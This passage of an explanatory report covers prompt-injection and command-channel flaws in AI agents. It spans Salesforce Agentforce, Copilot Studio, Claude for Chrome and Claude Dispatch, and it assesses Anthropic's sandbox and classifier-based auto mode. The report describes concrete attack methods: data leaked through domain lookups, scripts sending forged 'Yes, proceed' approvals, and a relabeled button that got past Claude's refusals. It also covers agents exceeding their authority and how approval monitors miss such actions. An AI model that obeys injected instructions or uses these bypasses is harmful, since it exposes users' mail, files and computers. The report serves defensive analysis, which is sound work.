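Salesforce accepted that the injection worked but called the way the data got out "configuration-specific", since customers could already require human approval. According to CSO Online, Capsule replied that the defaults were insecure. After the VentureBeat article appeared, a Salesforce spokesperson said that the company had "remediated the specific scenario described" and that confirmation was now on by default for email actions. The evidence for the new default is weak, because the statement comes from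 Claw Times, which credits VentureBeat but misread what the same article said about Microsoft's patch. The quoted statement also doesn't specify whether the new default applies to agents that customers had already built.

In June 2026 Zenity Labs reported the third leak, SalesBleed. The agent again read instructions from a lead form, but this time the data left in domain-name lookups, much like the data leaked from ChatGPT's code sandbox. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the lookups got around Salesforce's filter on untrusted addresses, which the company finished repairing on 18 August. Requiring confirmation for emails could not have stopped the theft, because the agent did not send any.

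Salesforce made a more useful change than Microsoft but informed its customers less well. Its new default can stop any injection that tries to send an email, however the attacker words it, if the person asked to confirm the email notices the problem. Microsoft's fix may stop only text that imitates a system message. But Microsoft issued a CVE, and its customers did not have to do anything. Salesforce had issued neither a CVE nor an advisory for PipeLeak when Capsule published its findings.

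### What the person confirming can see

Confirmation designs differ in how much the person confirming can see. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers developers two designs for its own agents. In one, the user sees the proposed action and approves or rejects it. In the other, the agent hands the task to the developer's software, which can change the details before carrying it out. Oracle's *Keep a Human in the Loop* similarly recommends that an employee be able to review, update and approve emails to customers. In its reported statement, Salesforce does not specify what its confirmation screen shows.

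A sales agent routinely emails strangers, and an attacker who fills in a lead form appears to have asked the company to get in touch. An unknown address therefore doesn't warn the employee of an attack, though it might alarm the user of a personal assistant. The employee needs to see the whole message, because neither the subject line nor a summary by the manipulated model would reliably reveal a list of other customers' phone numbers.

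An attacker could also make a leak harder to notice by asking for less data. A reply that mentioned what three similar companies had paid might look like an ordinary sales email, even though deal sizes were among the data Zenity extracted in SalesBleed. To catch the leak, the employee would have to know that the prices were confidential and still be reading carefully after approving dozens of harmless emails.

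Vendors must also decide which emails need confirmation. Microsoft let another of its agents, Copilot Cowork, send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. Willison (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, explains that such a message could include images from an outside site. When the user opened it, the request for the images could give an attacker links for downloading the user's files.

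### An agent that has to wait

Paz objected to Salesforce's answer, saying that an agent which needs approval for everything is "just a human clicking through the agent's actions". Capsule sells automatic checks on agents and announced $7 million in funding on the day it disclosed the flaws, so Paz had a commercial reason to criticise human approval. But Salesforce's marketing supports the objection. Salesforce presents its sales agent as working around the clock, and quotes a remark that the company "could never scale enough humans" to contact so many people. In *How Agentforce Lead Nurturing Agents Generated $100M+ Pipeline Under Rate-Limited Infrastructure*, Mhatre credits automated workflows with more than 10,000 sales opportunities and 1,500 closed deals.

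If an agent writes 1,000 emails a day and an employee spends 30 seconds checking each one, the review takes more than eight hours. The company still saves the time it would have taken to write the emails, but leads who write in at night get no reply until morning, and the company needs more reviewers as the number of leads grows.

Asking for confirmation is much less disruptive when an employee is already working with the agent, as in PipeLeak, where the attack began with someone's request to review a lead. Glean also makes agents for businesses, and its *Human in the loop experience for actions* explains that they ask before sending an email or changing a record, but only in interactive sessions in its web app. Builders can also exempt steps they consider safe. These limits keep automation useful, but the confirmation prompt doesn't protect agents that run with nobody present.

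Automatic checks could fill some of that gap. Copilot Studio lets outside security software approve or block an agent's use of a tool, and Capsule uses small language models to judge each action before the agent takes it. Elia Zaitsev, chief technology officer of the security firm CrowdStrike, told VentureBeat that judging an agent's intent "cannot always work". CrowdStrike sells a rival approach, which monitors what agents do.

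For unattended agents, tighter permissions would probably do more than a confirmation step. An agent answering a new lead needs that lead's record and some product information. If the platform let it read nothing else during the task, an injected instruction could not extract the rest of the database by email, web address or domain-name lookup, and nobody would have to approve each message. The agent could no longer use other customers' histories to tailor its replies, which some companies would miss. VentureBeat suggests restricting outgoing email to the company's own domains, which suits an internal agent but would stop a sales agent from replying to leads.

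### Who is responsible for the settings

Salesforce's phrase "configuration-specific" implies that customers share responsibility for what their agents can do. There is a good case for this, because Salesforce tells customers to give the agent its own account and "the right permissions", and only they know which records are confidential and who may receive them. Some customers are careless with permissions. Kayne McGladrey, a senior member of the engineering association IEEE, told VentureBeat that companies clone employees' accounts for their agents, which then use far more permissions than a person would.

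But no setting would have changed how Copilot Studio joined a stranger's comment to the builder's instructions, because the vendor controls that step. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) points out that the platform's no-code interface lets any employee build agents, so the people choosing the settings may not be security specialists or even programmers. Tenable used a simple injection to make an agent leak credit card data and book a trip for $0. Someone who builds an agent without writing code is likely to keep most of the vendor's defaults, so the vendor in effect chooses the protection for many of its customers.

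Salesforce took on some of that responsibility by making confirmation the default. It is fair to hold customers responsible for the result of turning it off if they know what happened without it. On the day Capsule published, customers could learn about PipeLeak from the press but not from a Salesforce advisory.

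## Claude's browser extension and Dispatch: who may give the agent commands

The attacks on Copilot Studio and Agentforce worked because a model treated a stranger's text as an instruction. The weakness in Anthropic's agent Claude was in the ordinary code around the model. Between December 2025 and May 2026, researchers from four security firms reported that an attacker could send Claude commands through channels Anthropic built for the user. Three of the reports concerned Claude for Chrome, the browser extension, and one concerned Dispatch, a feature for sending tasks from a phone to a computer.

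Anthropic could in principle fix these flaws completely, unlike prompt injection. It stopped the first attack in 20 days, but the later reports showed that the check it had added was too coarse.

### Any website could give the orders

Claude for Chrome puts the agent in a browser side panel. From there it can open and read pages and act on sites where the user is already signed in. Anthropic let its own website, claude.ai, send the extension a sample task to help new users get started. The extension passed the prompt in that message to Claude as if the user had typed it.

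*ShadowPrompt*, by the security firm Koi, explains how outsiders could use this channel. The extension accepted messages from any web address ending in claude.ai. One of those addresses hosted code from Arkose Labs, which supplies the puzzles Anthropic uses to keep out bots. An old version of a puzzle was still online, and a flaw in it let other websites run their own code inside it. An attacker's page could load the puzzle invisibly and send Claude a prompt from inside it, so the victim only had to visit the page. Koi used the flaw to obtain lasting access to a Google account. According to Koi, more than 3 million people had the extension.

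Koi reported the flaw on 26 December 2025, and Anthropic confirmed it the next day. On 15 January 2026 Anthropic released a stricter check, which accepted messages only from claude.ai itself and not from other addresses ending in claude.ai. Koi repeated its attack three days later, and the extension rejected it. Users with version 1.0.41 or later are safe from this attack.

Anthropic closed the report on 27 January but reopened it two days later, because a flaw in the puzzle still exposed people with older versions of the extension. Koi then reported the flaw to Arkose Labs, which blocked the old page on 19 February and so protected users who had never updated. Vendors often skip this step. Koi retested everything on 24 February and praised Anthropic's security team for its speed.

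The stricter check also ruled out similar attacks through flaws at other claude.ai addresses. But the extension still acted on any prompt that arrived from claude.ai, where other browser extensions can run code even though outside websites normally cannot.

### ClaudeBleed: the right address and the wrong sender

Many browser extensions add their own scripts to the pages a user visits. A translation tool, for example, does this to replace the text on a page. When an extension added a script to claude.ai, the script's messages came from claude.ai, so they passed Anthropic's new check. Claude for Chrome could identify the site a message came from but not the program that had sent it.

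The browser-security firm LayerX reported this flaw, which it named ClaudeBleed, on 27 April 2026. Its test extension declared no permissions but registered a script to run on claude.ai. LayerX used the script to make Claude share a file from the user's Google Drive with an outsider and copy code from a private GitHub repository. In another test Claude summarised the user's last five emails, sent the summary to an outside address and deleted the sent message.

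Claude asked for confirmation before sensitive actions, but LayerX could answer for the user by repeatedly sending "Yes, proceed" through the same channel. The extension did not tie an approval to a particular action or check who had given it. Claude consistently refused some other requests, such as sharing company-owned files with outsiders. LayerX says it got around such refusals by relabeling a "Share" button as "Request feedback" and then asking Claude to click it. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security said in CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension* that watching an agent's prompts is not enough to catch such an attack, because the altered page makes the action look legitimate.

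Anthropic replied on 28 April that it already had a report of the same issue and had prepared a fix removing the part of the extension that received these messages. That would have closed the channel to every sender. But when version 1.0.70 came out on 6 May, LayerX found that the channel was still there. Anthropic had instead added an approval box for actions such as opening or summarising a page.

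The box did help. It appeared in Claude's side panel, which Chrome keeps separate from web pages, so another extension could not click it. LayerX still found two ways past it:

- Users could switch from "Ask before acting", the default, to "Act without asking", a mode that spares them constant interruptions. In that mode no box appeared.
- An attacker could interfere with the way the side panel started and open a panel that behaved much as if the user had chosen "Act without asking", even when the user had not.

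SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability in Claude Extension for Chrome Exposes AI Agent to Takeover* also reported that the attacker could make the switch without the user being notified. Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment.

LayerX proposed several remedies. One was for claude.ai to sign its requests so that the extension could recognise real ones. This would probably be weak alone, because a script running inside the page can often use whatever the page uses to sign. Another was to tie each approval to one action and prevent its reuse, which would have defeated the repeated "Yes, proceed". Removing the channel, as Anthropic had said it would, looks simpler than either. Users would no longer have been able to start a sample task from the website, but they could have started it from the side panel.

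### Nine permitted tasks

By 21 May, when Manifold Security reported two more flaws, Anthropic had further restricted what the website could send Claude. In version 1.0.72, the website could no longer send its own text and could only choose one of nine tasks, whose prompts were stored in the extension. According to The Hacker News, three tasks were practice exercises and three operated the websites of DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow. The remaining three read the user's Gmail, calendar, and latest Google Doc with its comments.

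This allowlist greatly limited what an attacker could do. It did not include sharing a Drive file with a stranger or copying private code. The attacker also could not add an instruction to send the results somewhere, and another extension cannot read the side panel where Claude displays them. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) warned in July that a rogue extension could make Claude send emails and copy private repositories, but LayerX had demonstrated those attacks before the allowlist existed. The article was right, however, that the allowlist "changed what could be asked, but not who could ask it".

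Manifold's forged click exploited this gap. Browsers mark whether each click came from a person or a script, but Claude for Chrome ignored the mark. Any other extension that could run a script on claude.ai could therefore add the button that starts a task and click it.

The fixed prompts also restricted Claude's behaviour less than they might seem to. TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'* describes one task in which Claude searches the inbox for promotional emails and clicks their unsubscribe links. An attacker could email the user a prompt injection and then forge the click that makes Claude read it, without waiting for the user to start the task. Neither The Hacker News nor TechRadar describes a test of this combination, and Claude's training against injections might well defeat it. But the fixed prompts limit what an attacker can ask only as long as Claude ignores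 instructions it finds in the mail.

Manifold scored the forged click at 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in "Act without asking". The mistake in the code is the same in both, but in the default mode the user must approve the task before Claude can read their mailbox, while in "Act without asking" Claude starts reading at once. The lower score may slightly understate the risk in the default mode. The approval box would appear in Anthropic's own panel, for a task that Anthropic wrote, while the user had claude.ai open, so many people would assume they had started the task themselves.

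Manifold suggested a one-line fix that rejects any click marked as coming from a script. This would stop the reported attack without inconveniencing real users, but it might not stop a close variant. An extension that can alter the page could make the button invisible and place it where the user was about to click, and the browser would then mark the click as genuine. Allowing the tasks to start only from the side panel would stop both attacks.

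The second flaw was that the side panel decided whether to ask for permission by reading its own address. If the address contained a certain setting, the panel skipped all permission checks from the start, and a red warning appeared only once the session was running. Only the extension could construct such an address at the time, so an attacker would have needed another flaw to exploit this one. Such a flaw is plausible, since LayerX had opened a similarly privileged panel in version 1.0.70.

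### "Duplicate", "informative" and "resolved"

Anthropic acknowledged Manifold's two reports within a day and then closed both. It said the forged click was part of a trust-boundary problem it was already tracking under the ClaudeBleed report, which "remains open pending a complete fix". It closed the report on the panel's address as informative, a label for useful reports that don't require a fix, reasoning that only the extension sets this option, and only for tasks the user has told it to run unattended.

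Each decision is defensible on its own. Companies that pay for bug reports commonly close duplicate reports of known problems, and keeping one record for each problem makes sense. It is also fair to rank an option that no attacker can reach as less serious than one that any extension can reach. On the second point, Manifold argued that the panel should start in the asking mode every time, so that a future mistake elsewhere could not lead to the user's mail being read silently. That is a sensible precaution, but scheduled tasks have to run with nobody present, so Anthropic would have needed another way to record the user's permission for them.

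Anthropic's handling of the internal report is harder to defend. It had closed the forged-click report because the internal report would cover it, then marked the internal report resolved before 9 June. On 7 July Manifold compared the new version 1.0.80 with version 1.0.72 and found that both pieces of code were byte-for-byte identical across the two versions. The Hacker News checked all 90 JavaScript files in the same release and confirmed that both flaws were still there.

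As of 14 July, The Hacker News had found no public response from Anthropic to Manifold's findings, no advisory and no CVE. Anthropic may have decided that the allowlist and the approval box were enough. That is defensible in the default mode, where the attacker can only propose one of nine known tasks and the user can decline. It is much less defensible for people who had turned on "Act without asking", who most needed to hear about the flaw.

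Version 1.0.80 is also the latest that anyone appears to have tested publicly. Anthropic took the extension out of beta in August and now offers it, as Claude in Chrome, on all paid plans, according to GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026). Anthropic may have fixed the forged click before or since, but no one can confirm this until someone publishes a test of a newer version. Malwarebytes advised users to turn off "Act without asking" and remove any extension they do not fully trust. The Hacker News gave similar advice but noted that changing the mode only restores the approval box and does not prevent the forged click.

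### Dispatch: from a web page to the whole computer

Dispatch, which Anthropic introduced in the spring of 2026, lets a user send a task from a phone to Claude Desktop. That app can read and change files on the user's computer and run commands there. *ThisBash Escape*, Weizman's report for the firm Forever Security, showed that Dispatch also accepted commands from an ordinary signed-in session on claude.ai. The website showed no link to Dispatch, but a script on the page could still reach it. Like the extension, Dispatch accepted a command because it came from the right site.

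Weizman's test used a script on claude.ai to send Claude four prompts asking it to install a software package. Claude did not install it immediately, because the package was unfamiliar, but did so after a reassuring message that appeared to come from the user. The package then opened the computer's calculator, which researchers often use as a harmless way to show that they could have run another program, such as one that steals files.

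Claude asked for approval during Weizman's test. According to Anthropic's documentation, Dispatch forwards such requests to the user and denies them after ten minutes without a reply. This rule works well when the user is away from the phone, as long as nobody else can reply. In the test, the requests appeared on the web page, where the script clicked any "Allow" button once a second. An attacker could therefore answer Dispatch's requests, whereas other extensions could not reach the approval box that Anthropic had added to the Chrome extension on 6 May.

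The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) reports that the attack required the computer to be awake, with Claude Desktop open and Dispatch turned on. In the test, the browser and the app were on the same computer. Weizman says an extension could also have reached a different computer signed in to the same Claude account, so a malicious extension in someone's home browser could run programs on their work laptop. Forever Security has seen personal accounts set up this way on its customers' work computers, but it did not demonstrate the attack across two machines and reports no real attacks.

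### How much protection is the need for a bad extension?

ShadowPrompt worked on anyone who opened a malicious web page. ClaudeBleed, the forged click and the Dispatch flaw work only if the victim has another extension that the attacker controls and that can run scripts on claude.ai. This lowers the risk considerably, because an attacker can't just send an email and wait, as in the attacks on ChatGPT and Copilot. Users with no other extensions are not exposed to these three attacks.

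Most people who have browser extensions cannot judge them well. The Hacker News notes that the extension in the Dispatch attack could be malicious from the start, or it could be a legitimate one that has a security flaw or received a compromised update. Choosing an extension carefully does not protect a user from a bad update a year later. LayerX thinks an extension like its own, with no declared permissions, would probably pass a security review. An employer might not notice the attack either, because the browser's activity and network connections can look normal throughout, according to TechRadar.

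How much Claude adds to the danger depends on what the attacking extension could already do. If the user has let it read and change data on every website, it can read their Gmail without Claude. If it can run only on claude.ai, ClaudeBleed gave it access to the user's mail, files and code on other sites. The Dispatch flaw let either kind of extension run programs on the computer, which Chrome is designed to prevent. That makes it the most serious of the three flaws, although it affected fewer people because only Dispatch users were exposed.

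Koi and Forever Security both sell products that help companies control browser extensions, so they have a commercial interest in making such attacks look important. But there is little doubt that the flaws are real, because Anthropic accepted ShadowPrompt and the Dispatch flaw as valid, and The Hacker News confirmed Manifold's findings in the code.

### Retiring a feature as a fix

Weizman reported the Dispatch flaw on 14 May. Anthropic accepted the report on 19 May but closed it as a duplicate, because it had earlier found the same problem itself. On 13 October, the researchers say, they heard from Anthropic that it planned to retire Dispatch, if possible by the end of the month. Forever Security published its findings on 4 November, while the flaw was still exploitable.

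Removing a feature is the most thorough repair a vendor can make. It stops the reported attack and every variant that depends on the feature, and the vendor does not have to design a new check correctly. But everyone who used the feature loses it, and the flaw remains during the time the vendor has to give them to switch to an alternative.

Anthropic wound Dispatch down in stages. In August its help page, *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork*, offered the feature in beta to Pro and Max subscribers. By 30 October Anthropic had closed it to new users, while existing ones could "keep using it for now". The page did not mention the flaw or the planned retirement. It warned that a manipulated instruction could lead to actions that were hard or impossible to undo, and it told users to trust every app and service in the chain. But it described that chain as a phone and a computer, so a reader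 who followed the advice would have had no reason to think about browser extensions.

Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *Anthropic tue Claude Dispatch, son agent piloté depuis le smartphone* that Anthropic emailed users on 30 November to say it would shut Dispatch down in stages from 7 December. Existing users therefore still had Dispatch on 5 December, nearly seven months after Weizman's report. According to Januschewsky (2026), in *Claude Dispatch migrieren*, each account gets seven days' notice inside Dispatch. After that, the user can no longer send it messages or connect a new phone, and Dispatch disappears from the desktop app and the web. Ending messages matters more for security than removing Dispatch from view, because the attack never needed a visible link. Anthropic's help page gives no calendar dates for these steps, so users cannot tell how long their own accounts will stay exposed.

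The loss to users is limited. Scheduled tasks that Dispatch runs on the user's own computer will stop, but those in the cloud will continue. Januschewsky gives the example of a weekly report that fails to arrive one Monday morning. Users who want to keep their chats and Claude's saved memory also have to export them themselves. Anthropic says the replacements do not match Dispatch feature for feature.

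It isn't clear whether the flaw led Anthropic to retire Dispatch. Anthropic announced the plan to the researchers who had reported the flaw, which suggests a connection, but it was also merging Claude's chat with Cowork, the product that Dispatch belonged to, and may have wanted to drop Dispatch anyway. Either way, a warning in May would have let people turn Dispatch off at once. Anthropic could also have tried to make Dispatch refuse commands from claude.ai, since its instructions to users mentioned only the phone and desktop apps. That may have been difficult if the apps and the website shared a login system, but Anthropic has not publicly explained why it let Dispatch keep accepting those commands.

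### The same design in other features

Forever Security argues that retiring Dispatch does not remove the root cause, because other Claude features also wrongly treat being signed in to claude.ai as proof that the user has authorised a command on their computer. It names Claude Code Remote Control, which lets a user direct a coding session on their computer from elsewhere, and Cowork, whose sessions can involve the user's computer in a wider range of tasks. Weizman writes that an extension could carry out the same attack through either feature.

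The first half of this argument is well supported. Anthropic's *Get started with Cowork* confirms that a user can start a session on claude.ai and Claude can then reach local files, the browser and the computer while the desktop app is open. Januschewsky recommends Remote Control and Cowork as successors to Dispatch, so some users will move from the retired feature straight to the ones Weizman named. The second half is so far only a claim. Weizman's report includes no test of either feature, though he promises a follow-up. For an attack to work, approval requests would have to appear where a script could click them, and Claude would have to follow the instructions, as it did in the Dispatch test, but either condition might not be met.

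Anthropic could fairly reply that almost every online service treats a signed-in session as the user. If a rogue extension is running on a bank's website, the bank cannot easily tell it from the customer either. But many banks ask for confirmation on a separate device before a large transfer, partly because they can't trust what happens in the browser. Claude could also ask for confirmation before it runs a command on someone's computer, showing the request only in the phone app or in a desktop window that web pages cannot reach. Users could still work remotely, but they would have to approve requests on their phone now and then, and people who find that tiresome would look for a mode that skips this step.

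## Claude Code and Claude in Chrome: from approval prompts to automatic checks

By the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, started in a mode that lets Claude run commands without asking. Anthropic had designed the product around approval prompts but has since replaced most of them, first with a sandbox and then with a second model that approves or blocks actions for the user. In August 2026 it added these model-based checks to its browser extension, Claude in Chrome. Anthropic made the changes because it found that people were not really using the approval prompts, rather than in response to any single reported flaw.

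### Why people approve almost everything

At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Its users were mostly developers, who could be expected to understand these requests. Approval fatigue still appeared within weeks, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approved 93% of prompts in March. By August they approved 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

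A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands an agent proposes are harmless and a careful user would approve those too. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

Anthropic's better evidence comes from an experiment in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a test environment. Partway through, the vendor changed the text of one approval prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That fall is consistent with habit, although most testers approved the command even early on. Developers on their own computers are probably more careful, because the testers had none of their own work at stake.

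Independent research supports the general point but does not yet show the decline. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Participants who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40.3% of the time. They read the prompts to some extent, since 88% let the assistant phone the airport but only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling.

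Fewer prompts did not make Yan's participants stricter. One group saw only ten prompts, because a model had handled the rest, and approved 46.1% of the same seven actions. Another group set rules in advance for actions such as spending money or deleting files. They chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that, among developers, problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents harming files. In 80 of these the user had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt had not made clear what the command would do, with some reports involving both. A request to run a setup script, for instance, looks routine whatever the script contains. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed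 115 others. They warn toolmakers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. But *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) still lists it as a hypothesis that developers review less closely as requests mount up, so the evidence for the fall from 17% to 5% comes mainly from Anthropic's own experiment.

### A sandbox with file and network limits

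Anthropic first responded by having Claude Code ask users for permission less often. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox that users could turn on in Claude Code. The operating system enforces the sandbox on the commands Claude runs and on any programs those commands start.

The sandbox lets Claude change files only inside the project folder. It also requires Claude's network connections to go through a program outside the sandbox, which allows approved sites and prompts the user about new ones. According to Anthropic, both limits are necessary because a hijacked agent could send out the user's login keys without the network limit, and could escape the sandbox and gain network access without the file limit.

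Claude doesn't ask for approval when it works within these limits. In Anthropic's internal use, the number of prompts fell by 84%. The remaining prompts concern something outside the limits and deserve more attention, though Yan's results give some reason to doubt that they will get it.

Anthropic calls the sandbox safe but "high-maintenance" because users must configure each new capability, and tasks that need the network or the rest of the computer break the isolation. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox controls whether each command is sandboxed, so a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's click can still get a command run outside it.

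A network allowlist can also let data out through a site that it has to permit. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, ran code in a sealed virtual machine that needed access to Anthropic's servers. An outside report showed that a malicious file could give Claude instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude then uploaded the user's files to that account, and the sandbox allowed it because the address was on the list. Anthropic now blocks requests that don't use the session's own key, regardless of how the malicious instructions are worded.

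### How auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 for people who would otherwise turn off the prompts. A classifier, at first running on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, takes over the user's job of approving actions. As Anthropic describes it, the process works like this:

1. Claude Code allows some actions without any check. These include reading and searching files, and editing files inside the project folder.
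2. Other actions, such as shell commands, web requests and the use of connected services, go to the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the commands Claude has issued. It does not receive Claude's explanations or anything Claude has read.
3. A fast first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking.
4. If the first stage flags an action, a second stage considers the same material again, this time with step-by-step reasoning, and makes the decision.
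5. If it blocks the action, Claude gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running with no user present, it stops.

A separate detector, which Anthropic calls a probe, scans web pages, files and other material before Claude reads them. If the material looks like an injection, the probe adds a warning.

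The classifier's view is deliberately narrow so that an attacker's text on a web page never reaches it and Claude's arguments can't sway its decisions. If Claude tries to send the user's passwords to an unknown address, the classifier can detect that nobody asked for this without knowing which page prompted the attempt. However, it can't tell where Claude got a detail. If Claude proposes to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the job number came from a proper search or a guess.

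Anthropic published these error rates in March:

| Test set | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions in Anthropic employees' sessions | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real actions that went beyond what an employee wanted | 52 | 17% missed |
| Invented attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |

The 17% figure comes from nine missed actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

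Anthropic could have missed fewer excessive actions by using only the first stage, which missed 6.6% of the real ones but also blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the second stage cuts wrong blocks from 85 to about four in every 1,000 ordinary actions. That tradeoff is reasonable for a tool meant to run for hours, and Anthropic was open about the drawback, writing that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

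### Is auto mode better than the user?

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the early version of auto mode on 128 tasks with deliberately vague instructions. In one, the user asked Claude to cancel a stale job on a shared computer cluster where similarly named jobs belonged to other people. Across all the tasks, auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions (81.0%) that went beyond the user's authority.

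Of those 115 actions, 51 were file edits inside the project folder, which the classifier does not check. For example, when Claude could not find the command to cancel a job, it sometimes edited the list of jobs instead. Anthropic exempts such edits because developers can review and undo them with version control, but that helps little when the file controls something already running. The classifier also missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it did check, and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues say these rates are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they made the task hard by placing permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Their test still shows that auto mode is poor at judging what a vague request permits.

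To strengthen the classifier further, Anthropic hired the safety firm Apollo Research to attack it. After Anthropic made changes based on the results, the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks included some that Anthropic had never seen, so the classifier had done more than memorise the reported ones. On 14 August Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in late October it announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

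Anthropic's main argument for the new default was the experiment with the 1,053 testers. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers had refused 13.6%. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had refused. Its performance also stayed level through long sessions. Even if developers were three times as careful with their own work as the testers were, auto mode would have caught about twice as many of these commands as they would.

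Two other results provide only limited evidence for auto mode. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But people chose their own mode, and those who kept approving by hand may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic also commissioned a test from the firm Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The latest Claude models had a failure rate of only 0.09% on this test without any safeguards, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop, and the result mostly reflects the models' training.

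Auto mode seems to reduce usefulness only slightly. Users of auto mode on business plans submit about 25% more code changes, although keen users may also be the first to adopt it. At the payroll company Gusto, about one session in ten includes a blocked action. Auto mode also ignores some permissions that users granted earlier. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules covered programs such as Python, which can run any code. Auto mode ignores rules that broad because they would let the riskiest commands bypass the classifier.

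### The browser tests of August 2025 and August 2026

Claude in Chrome began in August 2025 as a pilot with 1,000 users. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) reported 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. In one successful attack, an email posing as a security notice got Claude to delete the user's messages. Anthropic ran these tests with Claude acting on its own, but by default the product asked users for approval before high-risk actions such as publishing, buying or sharing personal data.

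A year later, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announced that Claude would now approve actions it considered safe, using the same mechanism as auto mode. Users can switch back to manual approval. Anthropic justified the change with new tests, in which it counted the attacks that reached the model:

| Model | Successful attacks without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
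|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7%, with the probes of November 2025 |
| Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0%, with current probes and classifier |
| Fable 5 | Not given | 0.3%, with current probes and classifier |

According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, a report on the model's safety tests, professional attackers supplied injections for 129 simulated browser environments. Each environment had ten attempts, and a program checked whether the harm had occurred. Another model, Mythos 5, failed on 29.7% of attempts without the safeguards and on none with them. Unlike the Trajectory Labs test, this one clearly included attacks that would have succeeded without the probes and classifier.

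Claude in Chrome's failure rates of 11.2% and, a year later, 0.3% come from different tests, so they don't show that the rate fell by that much. The later test used different and stronger attacks, left out attacks that Claude never came across, ran the models inside Cowork, and graded the results differently. Anthropic replaced its original test because its newest models had a 0% failure rate on it even without probes or classifiers.

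The results for Opus 4.5 depend heavily on the test. Anthropic's figure for the model with safeguards was 1.4% in November 2025, but the figure in the 2026 test was 16.7%, even with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025. The attacks had changed much more than the product. Comparisons within the 2026 test are more reliable, and they show a large improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.

### What 0.3% and 0% can show

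Even a 0.3% success rate adds up over many attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.003 and n = 1,000, this is 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. The chance is the same whether the attacker targets one user 1,000 times or sends one email to each of 1,000 users.

Another test in the system card shows that real attempts are far from independent. In a set of coding tasks, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios against Opus 5 with probes, and 0.18% of the attempts succeeded. If the attempts had been independent, about 12 scenarios would have had at least one success, but the successes were concentrated in only four. An attacker may therefore gain nothing by repeating a failed attack, but has good reason to send one that has worked to everyone.

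The 95% is also the chance of any successful attack, however minor. Anthropic checked the successful attacks on Fable 5 by hand and found that all of them were in low-severity scenarios, which it said it was working to mitigate. This is reassuring, but there were few successes to check. If Fable 5 faced the same 1,290 attempts as the models in the system card, 0.3% is about four successes. Even if a quarter of successful attacks were severe, a sample of four would include no severe ones about a third of the time.

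Zero successes do not prove a rate of zero. The usual upper limit is the highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no success in n attempts, which is roughly 3/n. For 1,290 attempts this is 0.23%, so the test gives little evidence that Opus 5 is safer than Fable 5. Attempts in the same scenario also resemble each other, so the effective number of trials could be closer to 129, which would raise the limit to about 2.3%.

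These limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test, and an attacker who adapts to the safeguards may do better.

### Willison's objection to protection by probability

Willison had liked Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT because it did not rely on a model to spot attacks. Auto mode does, so Willison (2026) was "unconvinced" by it in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Its classifier may catch an attack one time and miss it the next. He wanted coding agents to run by default in a sandbox that restricts file access and network connections the same way every time. A low miss rate is a good defence against accidents, but an attacker will look for the cases the classifier misses and exploit them.

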